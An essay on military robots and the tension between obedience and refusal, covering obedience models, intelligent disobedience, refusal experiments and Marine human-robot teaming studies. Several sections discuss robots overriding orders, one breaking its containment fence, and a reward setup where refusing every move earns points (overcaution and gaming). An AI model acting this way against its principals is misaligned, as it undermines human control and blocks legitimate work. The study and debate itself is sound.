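A robot that has fired a weapon cannot undo the shot, whereas a cart can turn around and come back. Wiener advised that people who cannot interrupt a machine should be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He was especially worried about learning machines that might control weapons after training on war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, such a machine might win by those rules at the expense of the country's survival.

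An army can respond by giving robots only slow, reversible jobs. It can also set tight limits on what they do, though a robot that loses its radio link may exceed those limits with nobody there to stop it. Otherwise the army needs robots that can recognise a bad order by themselves, which means giving up some obedience.

### Bryson's case for servants

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gave her chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) a deliberately provocative title, but she explains that by "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people you own. She makes four claims: servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, a robot can be a servant without being a person, it is right for people to own robots, and it would be wrong to let anyone think that robots are persons.

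Her main reason is that people decide everything about a robot, including its goals, so a robot cannot mind being frustrated unless somebody builds it to. She wants builders to back up each robot's memory and make its body easy to replace, so that nobody hesitates between saving a robot and saving a human from a burning building. This is good advice for infantry, who might otherwise risk their lives to recover a machine they have grown fond of.

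Bryson discusses military robots because they already existed and showed what could go wrong. She has no objection to software that improves human decisions, but she objects to the idea that the software makes the decision, because that idea lets the people in charge avoid blame. She sees no more reason to expect moral agency from an autonomous mobile gun than from a dishwasher.

This answers the part of Wiener's comparison that concerns cruelty, provided that robots cannot be treated cruelly. In the blog post *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) agrees that nobody should own a being with moral claims and concludes that people should not manufacture one, a conclusion she repeats in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*. The philosopher Adam Bales is less confident about what future machines will be like. In *Against Willing Servitude*, he argues that they might have the capacities that some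 prominent theories associate with consciousness, so people should take the possibility of machine consciousness seriously.

Even if Bryson is right about all of this, intelligence and subservience still conflict, because a robot with no interests of its own still has to decide where to get the plank. Her view does not require blind obedience either. She suggests it might be sensible to program a robot to report people who mistreat it, and perhaps to avoid them until its owner has been told. A servant in her sense can therefore refuse to cooperate with some people, if its owner chose to build it that way.

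### A formal model of obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, put the conflict into mathematics. A human and a robot want the same result, but only the human knows exactly what makes a result good. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features:

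value = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

For a route through a town, the features might be its length and how much of it is behind cover. The robot can measure both, but it has to estimate from the leader's orders how much weight the leader gives each. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning.

In the model, the human sometimes gives the wrong order. The chance of ordering an action is proportional to exp(value ÷ β), so a higher β means more mistakes. Suppose a leader must choose between two routes, and the better one is worth 2 points more. The leader orders the better route 88 percent of the time if β is 1 and 73 percent of the time if β is 2.

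Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. They define its autonomy advantage as how much better it does, on average, than if it had followed the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

They prove that, if the robot's model of the human is correct, its best policy is to take the action that looks best under its average estimate of the weights. On average, this policy never does worse than obeying, and it amounts to blind obedience only when the human never makes a mistake. For example, after 50 orders in which a leader accepted longer routes to stay behind cover, an order to cross an open street to save ten metres is probably a slip. The robot's advantage over obeying is eventually larger when the leader makes many mistakes, but the robot takes longer to learn because such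 a leader's orders are poor evidence of what he or she wants.

The results change when the robot's model of what the human wants is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models either left out some features the human cared about or included irrelevant ones. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they should have but still did better than blindly obedient robots. Those with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient robots.

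The squad at the two-storey house shows how this could happen. The leader knows that the squad's own machine gun covers the east window, so the leader orders the robot to go round to the back, a longer and more exposed route. If the robot's model includes only distance and cover, and assumes that leaders want a short route with plenty of cover, no set of weights can make this order correct. The robot will treat it as a mistake however many orders it has seen.

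Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the robot obeys its first few orders regardless of its own calculations. For each order, it checks whether weights estimated from that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. With the estimation method they recommend, the actions should almost always match, so frequent mismatches suggest that a feature is missing and that the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should for now "err on the side of obedience".

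This is good advice for a small unit, and the case for it may be stronger in practice than in the model. Each round in the simplified version is independent, so disobedience does not disrupt anyone's plans. In a real squad, a team leader may be about to cross a street because the robot is supposed to be watching it. If the robot has moved to a better position, the team crosses without cover.

### When refusal pays

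Refusing an order is simpler than choosing a different action, and its benefits and harms are easier to count. Suppose a leader gives a robot 100 orders, of which 10 are wrong. The robot recognizes and refuses 6 of the wrong orders, but it also refuses 5 percent of the 90 right ones, or 4.5 on average. It carries out the other 4 wrong orders, as a blindly obedient robot would, so those 4 don't affect a comparison between the two robots.

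The robot prevents 6 mistakes and causes 4.5 wrongful refusals. Refusal is therefore worthwhile only if executing a wrong order does more than 0.75 times (4.5 ÷ 6) as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Most wrong orders would probably do at least that much harm.

If the robot refuses 20 percent of the right orders instead, it wrongly refuses 18 orders and still prevents only 6 mistakes. Letting it refuse is then worthwhile only if a wrong order does more than three times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Three out of four refusals are unjustified, so the leader will probably start to override them without reading the reason.

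The quality of the orders also matters. If only 2 orders in 100 are wrong, a robot that catches the same share of them and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the rest prevents 1.2 mistakes and causes 4.9 wrongful refusals. The ratio of wrongful refusals to prevented mistakes rises to about 4. The same robot may therefore be useful under a tired or inexperienced leader but a nuisance under one who rarely gives wrong orders.

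The robot could also ask before refusing. Suppose each question takes 10 seconds of the leader's time and the leader always answers correctly. The robot then stops all 6 of the wrong orders it has noticed without blocking any right ones, but it has to ask about every order it would have refused.

| Per 100 orders, 10 of them wrong | 5% of right orders doubted | 20% of right orders doubted |
|---|---|---|
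| Wrong orders caught | 6 | 6 |
| Right orders doubted | 4.5 | 18 |
| Cost ratio above which refusal pays | 0.75 | 3 |
| Questions if the robot asks first | 10.5 | 24 |
| Leader's time at 10 seconds a question | 105 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Time spent per wrong order caught | 17.5 seconds | 40 seconds |

Asking is better than refusing outright if a wrongful refusal would delay the leader by more than about 23 seconds with the more accurate robot, or 13 seconds with the less accurate one. It usually would, because the leader has to notice the refusal, work out the reason and repeat the order.

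In the earlier fan-out example, a robot needed 20 seconds of attention for each order, or 2,000 seconds for 100 orders. The questions add about 5 percent to this total with the more accurate robot and 12 percent with the less accurate one. The extra time seems manageable unless the questions come during a firefight.

The leader may also give the wrong answer, because they are checking their own mistake. If the leader confirms half of the wrong orders, the more accurate robot prevents only three mistakes, at 35 seconds each. A question that includes the reason, such as "wire across the door, continue?", should work better than "are you sure?", because it gives the leader new information.

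### Guide dogs and intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs show that obedience and refusal can work well together. If a blind handler tells the dog to cross a road and a car is coming, the dog refuses to move. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machines working with people should have the same ability, and describes five steps that such a machine would go through:

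1. It keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety.
2. It interprets the handler's immediate order.
3. It infers how the handler plans to carry out the order.
4. It checks whether the plan conflicts with the order's purpose or with the standing goal.
5. If there is a conflict, it suggests an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the order.

The third step lets the machine object before the danger is close. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot could safely take the next turn its handler asks for, but the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage. The robot proposes another route straight away. A scout robot could do the same for a squad whose route ends at a blocked alley.

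Disobedience can also go further than refusal. A dog that pulls its handler round an obstacle briefly takes control of where they both go. At a higher level on Mirsky's scale, a warehouse robot breaks through the fence meant to contain it to remove explosives from a fire. An army could accept a robot that stops at a tripwire long before it accepted one that leaves its assigned area because it has calculated that leaving is best.

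Mirsky wants designers to keep ultimate control and to define clearly where a machine may act by itself. She recommends starting with fully cooperative work, such as guiding, before moving to areas such as law enforcement. She also worries that someone could exploit a machine's ability to disobey to get around its safeguards. The risk is greater in war, because an enemy who learns that a robot stops for tripwires can delay it with a piece of string.

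Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model the handler as the leader and the dog as the follower in a game. The leader proposes a move and knows whether it would reach the goal, but if it would not, the leader cannot tell whether it would cause harm. The follower knows whether the move would reach the goal, cause harm or do neither, and either obeys or blocks it. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful move and loses one for blocking any other. If a safe path to the goal exists, the players reach the goal when both play optimally, even though the follower gets no reward for arriving.

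The game also contains what Hornig and Mirsky call safety traps. In a courtyard where every exit is mined, for example, a robot correctly refuses each exit, earns a point each time and never reaches the house. A robot with this reward would therefore choose to be inside such a courtyard rather than outside it. In the game, the leader can prevent this by insisting on a move that reaches the goal whenever there is one. An army that judged its robots only by the accidents they avoided would encourage the same behaviour.

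In the game, the follower is always right about what is harmful and the surroundings do not change. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that neither is true in practice. Standing still is also often riskier for a squad's robot than for a guide dog, which can nearly always stop safely on the pavement. A robot that stops in a doorway during an attack may block the soldiers behind it.

### How a robot declines an order

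In *Sorry, I Can’t Do That* (2015), Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz list five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. Each can be put as a question:

- Does the robot know how to do it?
- Is it physically able to?
- Can it do it now, given its other goals?
- Does its role oblige it to obey this person?
- Would the action break a rule, such as a rule against causing harm?

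A squad would probably welcome a refusal on any of the first three grounds, since a robot doesn't help the squad by attempting a staircase it cannot climb. The question about roles matters because someone other than the leader may give the order. Briggs and Scheutz distinguish a supervisor, who can give ordinary orders, from an administrator, who can also give reserved ones. A squad might similarly let any rifleman stop a robot but only the leader send it into a building.

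They demonstrated the idea with a small humanoid robot on a table. A person told it to walk forward, but its sonar detected the table's edge, so it refused and explained that there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that this was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, the robot accepted the promise as an exception to its safety rule and walked forward on the next order.

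The robot's explanation mattered most here because it told the person what information was missing. Briggs and colleagues see refusal as the usual way for people who work together to discover a misunderstanding. However, the robot took the person's word that they would catch it. A squad leader who wrongly believes that a street is clear could persuade a robot to enter it just as easily.

People do listen to robots that object. In experiments described by Briggs and colleagues, participants told a robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including one it had just built. The robot protested about that tower, and about a third to a half of the participants ended the task before it had made all its protests. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the experiments tested how people respond to a refusal, not whether a machine can tell when to refuse. The results also suggest a danger for a small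 unit, because many participants gave way even though their orders were legitimate.

The wording of a refusal affects how people see the robot. Briggs and colleagues showed 58 people videos of a robot refusing either to give a hint in a board game or to look for money in someone's wallet. The robot refused with either a mild question or a direct rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint request and liked the robot less for it. There was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet request. A squad's robot should probably save its strongest warnings for serious danger, so that soldiers can tell from the first word how urgent a message is.

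### The soldier's duty to refuse

In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, the interviewer asks Briggs whether the military already offers a model, since soldiers train to follow orders but are also supposed to use judgement when an order seems illegal. Briggs agrees that the comparison is relevant.

American military law generally presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who disobeys an order presumed lawful takes the risk of being wrong. A soldier who thinks a lawful order is merely foolish can object, but must still carry it out.

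One practical reason to keep the duty to refuse narrow may be the number of lawful orders a robot would wrongly refuse. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and a robot catches 60 percent of unlawful orders but also refuses 5 percent of lawful ones. It refuses about 83 lawful orders for every crime it prevents. If each refusal causes only a minute's delay, preventing a murder is worth the delays. But if some of the 83 are orders to give covering fire, soldiers may die. If the robot refuses only in the plainest cases, and so wrongly refuses just one lawful order in 1,000, it refuses fewer than two lawful orders for every crime it prevents, provided that it still catches 60 percent of unlawful orders.

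Even the plainest cases can be hard for a machine to recognise. The order "Shoot the man by the wall" may be lawful or criminal depending on whether the man has dropped his rifle to surrender, so the robot has to get the facts right before any rule about orders can help.

There is still a strong reason to give robots some ability to refuse orders. An officer who wants to use soldiers to commit a crime has to find some who will go along with it, and completely obedient robots would remove that obstacle. But the officer might be able to get someone to switch off the robots' ability to refuse, which is much harder to do with soldiers.

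## What makes a machine a partner in a team

A machine needs more than the ability to refuse an order or choose a route to count as a partner. An elevator will not move while something blocks its doors, but nobody thinks of it as a colleague. Researchers have proposed some tests based on how the machine works with people and others based on how people see the machine. A robot can easily pass one kind of test and fail the other.

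### Working together or side by side

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) set two conditions for what they call joint activity. The participants must intend to work together, and each one's actions must depend on what the others do. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet. Army units that set out on related missions under a common timetable and have no further contact are only working in parallel. A robot that searches one house while the squad searches the next is also only working in parallel, even if it searches well.

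Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, list four things that joint activity requires of everyone involved:

- **A commitment to work together**, which they call the Basic Compact. It is usually unspoken, and it obliges anyone who is about to drop out to warn the others.
- **Mutual predictability.** Each participant can anticipate roughly what the others will do.
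- **Mutual directability.** Each can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.
- **Common ground.** The participants share the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the task depends on, and repair them when they drift apart.

An example that Klein and colleagues adapt from earlier work shows what the compact involves. Bob and Alice are driving home from a party, and Bob follows Alice because he does not know the way. If Alice has not agreed to lead him, she may lose him at a traffic light, and he may think she is lost when she takes side streets. Once she has agreed, she slows down and avoids the complicated short cut. A robot leading a squad to a wounded soldier has the same role as Alice. If it drives as fast as it can, it does its own task well but fails at the joint task of getting the squad there.

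Even people have to work to maintain common ground with each other. In an Army exercise that Klein, Woods and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure. A squad leader has to check in the same way if the robot does not confirm that it has received a change of plan.

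The requirements can also conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits may become harder for the operator to predict. The signals that make a machine easy to follow take time and attention, so every team member has to help keep the effort of coordination low. Fixed-threshold alarms do this poorly because they tend to go off too early or too late.

In 2004 the same researchers thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into the compact. They imagined that machines might one day be team members the way a young child or a novice can be, taking words too literally and missing nuances. Language software has become far better at nuance since then, and a robot that uses it could restate an order or ask what the order meant. It is harder to establish that a robot will keep a commitment, because one that has fluently agreed to watch a street may still stop watching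 without warning anyone.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, give two conditions for a machine to be a team player. Users need to see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and they need to be able to redirect it easily. Neither condition requires the machine to agree to anything, so an army can test for both without having to determine what goes on inside it.

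### How people see the machine

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) argue in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that people treat some machines as tools and others as something closer to a colleague. They give the example of a pilot who sets a heading on an autopilot much as a passenger chooses a floor in an elevator, but who would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman, although the pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases.

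In one model, six factors lead people to see a machine as a teammate: agency (the ability and authority to act when and how it chooses), benevolence, interdependence, rich communication, synchrony with its partners, and a focus on the team. The evidence for the model is still thin. When researchers asked workers about technologies the workers considered intelligent, about a third called the technology a teammate. In a later study, people who read stories about machines reported more commitment to a machine if its story described it as interdependent, communicative and focused on the team, but none of them had to rely on the machine.

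Lyons and colleagues name five elements that a team of humans and machines needs: agency, communication, a clear intent, shared mental models and interdependence. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works and what it will do. The list largely resembles the requirements for joint activity, but it adds agency and omits directability. Soldiers may well feel that a machine is more of a teammate if it acts without being told when or how, but their leader still has to be able to call it back.

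The most capable machines may be the hardest to understand. Lyons and colleagues describe a cooperative video game in which software that had learned by trial and error made its spaceship spin as it flew. People could not make sense of the spinning, but it did not stop a human partner from shooting at the target. A soldier may likewise be able to tolerate a robot's odd behaviour as long as the robot is predictable in whatever affects the soldier's own job.

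It is easy to make people feel that they are on a team with a computer. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, ran an experiment with 56 people and an ordinary desktop computer. Participants who were told that their result depended partly on the computer came to regard it as a teammate and were more open to its suggestions, although the computer itself was no better at teamwork than before.

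*From Tools To Teammates* (Phillips, Ososky and colleagues, 2011) examines such wrong impressions, mainly of military robots. It argues that robots have begun to move from tools to teammates, but that people have so little experience with intelligent robots that their mental models are primitive, often wrong and easily swayed by superficial features. Soldiers will misuse a robot if they overestimate it and leave it unused if they underestimate it. The transition therefore requires changes in soldiers' training as well as in the machines. Soldiers' impressions of a robot are also poor evidence of what it can contribute.

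### Four hard cases

The difference between autonomy and partnership is clearest in machines and animals that have one without the other.

| Case | Chooses its own movements | Warns without being asked | Soldiers can redirect it | Adjusts to the soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes by itself | Yes | No | No, once launched | No |
| Gas sensor with a buzzer | No | Yes | Only on or off | No |
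| Military working dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly to its handler |
| Hand-driven bomb-disposal robot | No | No | Yes | No |

A machine can be autonomous without being a partner. A homing missile such as the platoon's Javelin is one example, though it is autonomous for only a few seconds. The automated warehouse carts that Lyons and colleagues discuss are autonomous for longer. Such a cart may plan for itself where to put the stock but treat the people around it only as obstacles.

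The gas sensor has initiative but almost no autonomy. Its warning may save the squad, but the buzzer is just as loud when the squad is hiding as when it is resting. A partner would take the situation into account, perhaps by vibrating in the leader's pocket when the squad is hiding.

A partnership can evidently be worth having even if it is limited to one job and one person, as it is between an explosives search dog and its handler. The dog chooses where to sniff, and sits or lies down when it recognises a smell from its training. The handler can send it to another doorway, call it back, and often see from its posture that it is tired or unsure. The dog does not know what the mission is for and could not discuss it, but it is predictable and easy to direct, and the two watch each other closely. The dog's common ground is narrow and mostly with one person, so a new handler has to train with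 it before they can work well together.

Unlike the missile, bomb-disposal robots are steered by a person through almost everything they do. In research completed at the University of Washington in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American military bomb-disposal specialists. Some still gave their robots names and described feeling sad or angry when they lost one. The specialists thought these feelings did not affect their decisions, but that is hard for people to judge about themselves. The Washington Post reported in 2007 that an Army colonel had stopped a test of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. The robot was working as its designer intended, but the colonel found it inhumane to watch it drag itself along on its remaining legs.

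This kind of affection does not depend on autonomy or shared work. Lyons and colleagues make the same point with Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal. People respond to it socially, although it has little autonomy and nobody depends on it to get a job done. A platoon that judged partnership by its soldiers' feelings would count the bomb-disposal robot as a partner and might leave out a very useful sensor.

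### What the sceptics object to

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who had worked on the 1996 desktop computer experiment, argued in 2007 that robots would fail as teammates. In successful human teams, they argued, members share a goal and a mental model of the task, know their roles, trust each other, and put the group's needs before their own. A robot lacks a humanlike mental model, so it will misread situations that any person would understand. It also has no sense of self, so it has no needs of its own to put second. Groom and Nass expected people to come to distrust such a partner and reject it from the team. They complained that the field had made the robot teammate its goal without properly considering what the humans needed, and they wanted designers to look for other ways to organise groups of humans and robots.

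Their point about the self has some force in an infantry squad. A soldier trusts the person covering the street partly because that person has promised to do it, would be ashamed to fail, and may be killed too. A robot has no such reasons to be careful. *What, Why and When*, a review from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), objects to the word "team" itself, which suggests solidarity and members who surpass themselves for each other. The reviewers think the matter is urgent because the fashionable term influences a growing number of research programmes and budgets.

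Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, objects for a different reason. He thinks the idea of a machine teammate misleads designers, who should build powerful tools under human control.

He first rejects the assumption behind scales such as Sheridan and Verplank's, that more automation necessarily means less human control. A digital camera provides a high level of both, because it sets the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer decides what to photograph and when.

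He also argues that computers differ from people, and that designers who model them on a human colleague neglect what computers do best. A robot can have sensors that no person has and keep an exact record of everything it detects, and giving it a name and a voice improves neither ability.

Finally, like Bryson, he wants responsibility to stay with people, and he thinks that talk of a teammate blurs it.

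Shneiderman's kind of robot would be very useful at the two-storey house and would do most of what the partner did there. It would steer itself round the furniture, mark the tripwire in red on the leader's map, show its planned route before setting off, and go wherever the leader pointed. It could also show the east window as an alternative, as a navigation app shows a second route.

The remaining dispute is mainly about what should happen when the leader is not looking at the map. A tool under close human control works best when somebody has attention to spare for it, and a squad leader under fire has very little. Someone has to decide in advance whether the robot should then stop, carry on or interrupt the leader. Calling the robot a tool or a teammate also affects what soldiers expect of it. Those who regard it as a tool will probably check its work, while those who regard it as a teammate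 may assume that it would have warned them of any problem. Shneiderman's vocabulary is therefore safer for a robot that recognises only the dangers on a list.

### Partnership as a property of the work

One reply to Groom and Nass is that they should have looked for partnership in interdependence. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues take this approach in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, where they also call for machines that work less like tools and more like teammates. The designer asks which parts of the job depend on each other and what has to pass between the people and the machine for those parts to go well, without needing to ask whether the robot has a mind like a soldier's.

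In a 2019 Marine Corps Gazette article on the infantry, two Marine captains distinguish hard interdependence, in which one member cannot succeed without another, from soft interdependence, in which members could manage alone but do better together. Their example is a squad clearing a house. If the fire teams do not coordinate, each goes from room to room without knowing whether another team has already been there. Each team could clear a room by itself, so the benefit comes entirely from knowing what the others are doing. A robot that keeps everyone informed about which rooms are clear would provide part of that benefit without needing a sense of self.

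The example of working dogs partly supports this reply, since soldiers have not rejected them even though they lack a human mental model of the task. But dogs are social animals that people have bred for thousands of years to live and work with them, and a dog may well care about its handler. The example therefore shows that a partner doesn't need a human mind, but it leaves open whether a partner needs a mind at all.

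Groom and Nass's prediction that people would reject robots looks too strong in general, since many workers already call their technology a teammate. It may still hold for the most demanding roles. A robot's capacity for shame has little to do with whether it reports a tripwire. But when a pilot depends on a robot wingman for a whole mission, or a soldier lies wounded behind a wall, the thought that the robot has nothing to lose could matter a great deal.

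A weakness of defining partnership only as well-arranged dependence is that almost any good machine, including the gas sensor, then qualifies in some small way. It is probably better to treat partnership as a matter of degree that varies by task. For example, a robot can be a partner in finding the way through a building and an instrument when it carries the ammunition.

### How coactive design works

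Matthew Johnson turned this view into a procedure called coactive design, which he set out most fully in his 2014 doctoral dissertation. Wilcox and Chenoweth (2017), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Immediate Actions*, explain the method and apply it to a Marine fire team. Its main tool is a table that the designer fills in as follows:

1. Break the job into tasks and subtasks, and list the capacities each one needs, meaning whatever the performer has to know or be able to do.
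2. List the possible arrangements of the team. In one the robot performs the task and the people support it, and in another a person performs it and the robot supports.
3. For each capacity, give the performer a colour for how well it could manage alone, and give each supporter a colour for how much it could help.
4. Look for combinations in which help is necessary, useful or impossible.
5. For each combination worth supporting, work out who must observe what, who must be able to predict what, and how the members must be able to direct each other.
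6. Choose mechanisms that meet these requirements, such as a display or a spoken warning, and check whether they have upset anything else. If they have, go back to the table.

The colours mean different things for the two roles:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
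| Orange | Can do part of it but needs help | Must help if it is to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

If a teammate cannot help with a task (a red supporter), this does no harm as long as the performer can do the task reliably alone (green). If the performer can do the task but is not fully reliable (yellow), nobody can catch its mistakes.

Zach's 2016 thesis gives the example of a room search, which has yellow in both columns. A robot can search a room for an object by itself, but it will miss one on top of a tall table. A person who checks the table makes the search more reliable. Suppose the robot finds the object 90 percent of the time, and the person finds it in 80 percent of the searches where the robot fails. Together they succeed in 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 98 percent of searches. The gain depends on the person finding what the robot misses, so it is small if the robot fails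 because the room is dark and the person can't see in the dark either.

The search also illustrates the fifth step. The person must observe which parts of the room the robot has covered, or they will search the floor again. The robot must predict that somebody is coming to check the table, so it does not report the room as finished. Either must be able to direct the other, for instance by asking for a second look at a shelf. A more autonomous robot that searched faster but reported only "nothing found" would make this cooperation harder.

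### A robot in a Marine fire team

The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory began investigating Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) in 2013 because driving robots by hand tied up Marines. iHLS's *US Marines Want Autonomous Robotic Teams* quotes Colonel Jim Jenkins on the usual arrangement: "A marine is driving, so we haven't improved our manpower situation." Jenkins added that a robot sometimes takes more people than it saves, because others have to protect the driver.

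The early versions were scouting systems. In February 2015, at Carnegie Mellon University, a ground robot and a six-rotor drone that launched from its back searched for objects with almost no human guidance, according to Defense One's *Marines Testing Piggyback Hunter Drones* (2015). The following year, the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab showed a team of air and ground robots in a simulated indoor town at Quantico, Virginia. Brady's *Marine Corps Warfighting Lab tests autonomous reconnaissance* (2016) reports that operators gave the robots tasks without specifying how to do them. The head of the lab's ground combat branch said path and mission planning were going well and he wanted to take the scenario outdoors with Marines.

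By 2017 the concept had changed from several robots scouting for a unit to one ground robot that would replace the automatic rifleman in a four-person fire team. Wilcox and Chenoweth, two Marine captains at the Naval Postgraduate School, studied what this team would need when it met an enemy while on patrol. They chose these encounters because Marines have standard drills for them and carry them out with few signals and little time. They drew a decision tree based on the Marine Corps manual on patrolling and made tables for its decisions and actions. Each table covered three arrangements, with the robot, the team leader or another Marine as the performer.

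### One decision at first contact

The first decision in the tree is whether the team has met an enemy at all. Wilcox and Chenoweth divide it into sensing, recognising and deciding. Sensing includes hearing, sight and whatever extra sensors the robot carries, such as thermal cameras. Recognising means separating possible enemies from friends, and matching a signal, a movement or a sound to a known kind of situation. The table leads to these requirements:

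| Part of the decision | What members must observe | What they must be able to predict | How they direct each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Nothing extra | The robot will report anything unusual | The robot points the Marines towards it |
| Separating friend from possible enemy | Where their teammates are | Teammates will report possible enemy positions | Members ask for confirmation |
| Matching what they sense to a situation | Where the performer is aiming | Teammates will report a possible enemy | Members ask for confirmation |

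Wilcox and Chenoweth expect robots to be better at hearing and at seeing in poor light, and people to be better at recognising an enemy, which can depend on details such as posture or footwear. Suppose a robot's microphones pick up a metallic sound behind a wall. The robot can report the direction without first identifying the sound. The team leader looks and sees a man bending over something. The leader asks the nearest Marine for confirmation, and that Marine sees that the man is a farmer mending a pump. No member of the team could have reached this answer as quickly or as safely alone.

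The next question in the tree is whether the contact is an ambush. If it is, members must still be able to rely on each other to signal it, but the table no longer includes watching each other for cues or asking for confirmation, because there is no time. The captains judge that teaming during an ambush can even do harm by giving the people more to think about. If the patrol has seen an enemy who has not seen it, the team has more time than in any other kind of contact, and members are again required to ask for confirmation.

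The robot still cooperates to some extent in an ambush. In the tables for the actions that follow, it still reports the direction of incoming fire, which its sensors should determine more accurately than a person can. A short message that needs no answer can help people under fire, but they have no attention to spare for questions. The same robot, running the same software, is therefore more of a partner in a quiet street than in an ambush.

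### The requirements that resulted

Most of the shared requirements concern information. Wilcox and Chenoweth want the robot to filter what it senses, because a continuous stream of data would add to the mental load the project was meant to reduce. It should share tentative identifications and, when there is time, wait for a person to confirm them. Team members also have to signal where they are heading, so that two of them do not run for the same cover. Since human life comes first, the robot can move last, once it is clear where the others are going.

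The robot must also have a plan that the Marines understand before the patrol starts. Without one, the robot has nothing to compare with what it sees and no agreed way to communicate.

Every member must also be able to move, avoid obstacles and find cover without help. To find cover, a robot has to locate the enemy, notice objects in between, judge their size and judge what they are made of. If it could do each of these 95 percent of the time, and its errors were unrelated, it would get all four right only about 81 percent of the time. Wilcox and Chenoweth judged that a robot could not tell what objects are made of at all, so it might choose a large bush, which hides a Marine but does not stop bullets. They also noted that the machines of the time mistook long grass for an obstacle and ignored chairs. They suggested armouring the robot so that it can wait in the open until the Marines are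 safe and one of them can direct it to a good position.

They concluded that replacing a Marine with a robot built with 2017 technology would make the fire team less capable. They proposed studying other arrangements, such as adding the robot as a fifth member, keeping it in reserve, or having it carry heavy equipment along a planned route while the Marines form up around it.

The captains did this analysis on paper and did not test their tables with a robot or with a fire team in the field. They assumed that the team could reliably communicate and track its members' locations, which are two of the hardest things to do in combat. They also credited the robot with some abilities that it might have only in the future, and compared it with an experienced human team working as intended. The judgement that the robot would weaken the team is plausible, but we can infer little from it about how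 a present-day robot would perform, because machine vision has improved considerably.

The method was probably more useful than the conclusion, because it exposed a problem with the assignment. The laboratory had asked for a machine to replace a human, but coactive design works best when people and machines can divide the job in new ways. A robot that hears well but recognises people badly is a poor substitute for a rifleman, though it might be a good addition to a team of four riflemen.

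### What became of the programme

The research continued for at least two more years. In *Machines and Marines Collaborating*, a proposal for further student work, Boger sought to show that interdependence makes a Marine fire team more effective, which the earlier theses had largely taken for granted. A June 2018 thesis, *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication*, proposed ways to evaluate which information team members need to exchange. In *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Quick-Win Robot Analysis*, Comstock and Krajewski looked for machines that the Marines could adopt soon, and selected 10 of 46 aerial vehicles and five ground vehicles. In December 2018, Spada and Franco examined the decisions of leaders, from the squad leader to the battalion's operations officer, in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and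 Command (UTACC) Command and Control (C2) Framework*.

That work led to a checklist for leaders to go through before they use robots in an operation. *Designing and Provisioning for a Consistent C2 Approach for Marine-Machine Teaming* (Miller and Boger, 2019) describes the checklist and also warns against a "fallacy of replacement", in which planners look for savings instead of asking what a machine would add. A similar problem had come up in the fire-team study.

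UTACC seems to have wound down without a public announcement or a fielded robot teammate. By May 2019 the Marine Corps Gazette described the laboratory's work on interdependence as past work, with some research continuing at the Naval Postgraduate School. The Marine Corps budget plans of March 2019 include software to reduce the burden of controlling robots and a multi-purpose ground vehicle with interchangeable payloads. These aims are more modest than a robot rifleman, and such a vehicle could serve as an instrument or a partner depending on what the Marines put on it.

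The idea of a robot as a partner continued after the programme ended. General David Berger, then the Commandant of the Marine Corps, complained that Marines did not trust some unmanned systems that were already available. In Marine Corps Times' *Marines need to trust their robots like they trust each other*, he asks squad leaders to trust a machine the way they trust a Marine. The fire-team study suggests this would be too much trust when the robot has to choose cover and possibly too little when it detects a sound behind a wall.

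## Giving a machine the commander's intent instead of instructions

The Marine fire-team study identified what a robot and its teammates need to tell each other during a fight, but not how a leader should word the order that sends the robot out. "Drive to the garden wall" is easy to carry out and check, but it does not help a robot that finds the wall in ruins. Armies have long given human subordinates orders that explain their purpose, known as the commander's intent, and some researchers now want to give such orders to machines.

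### Mission command among people

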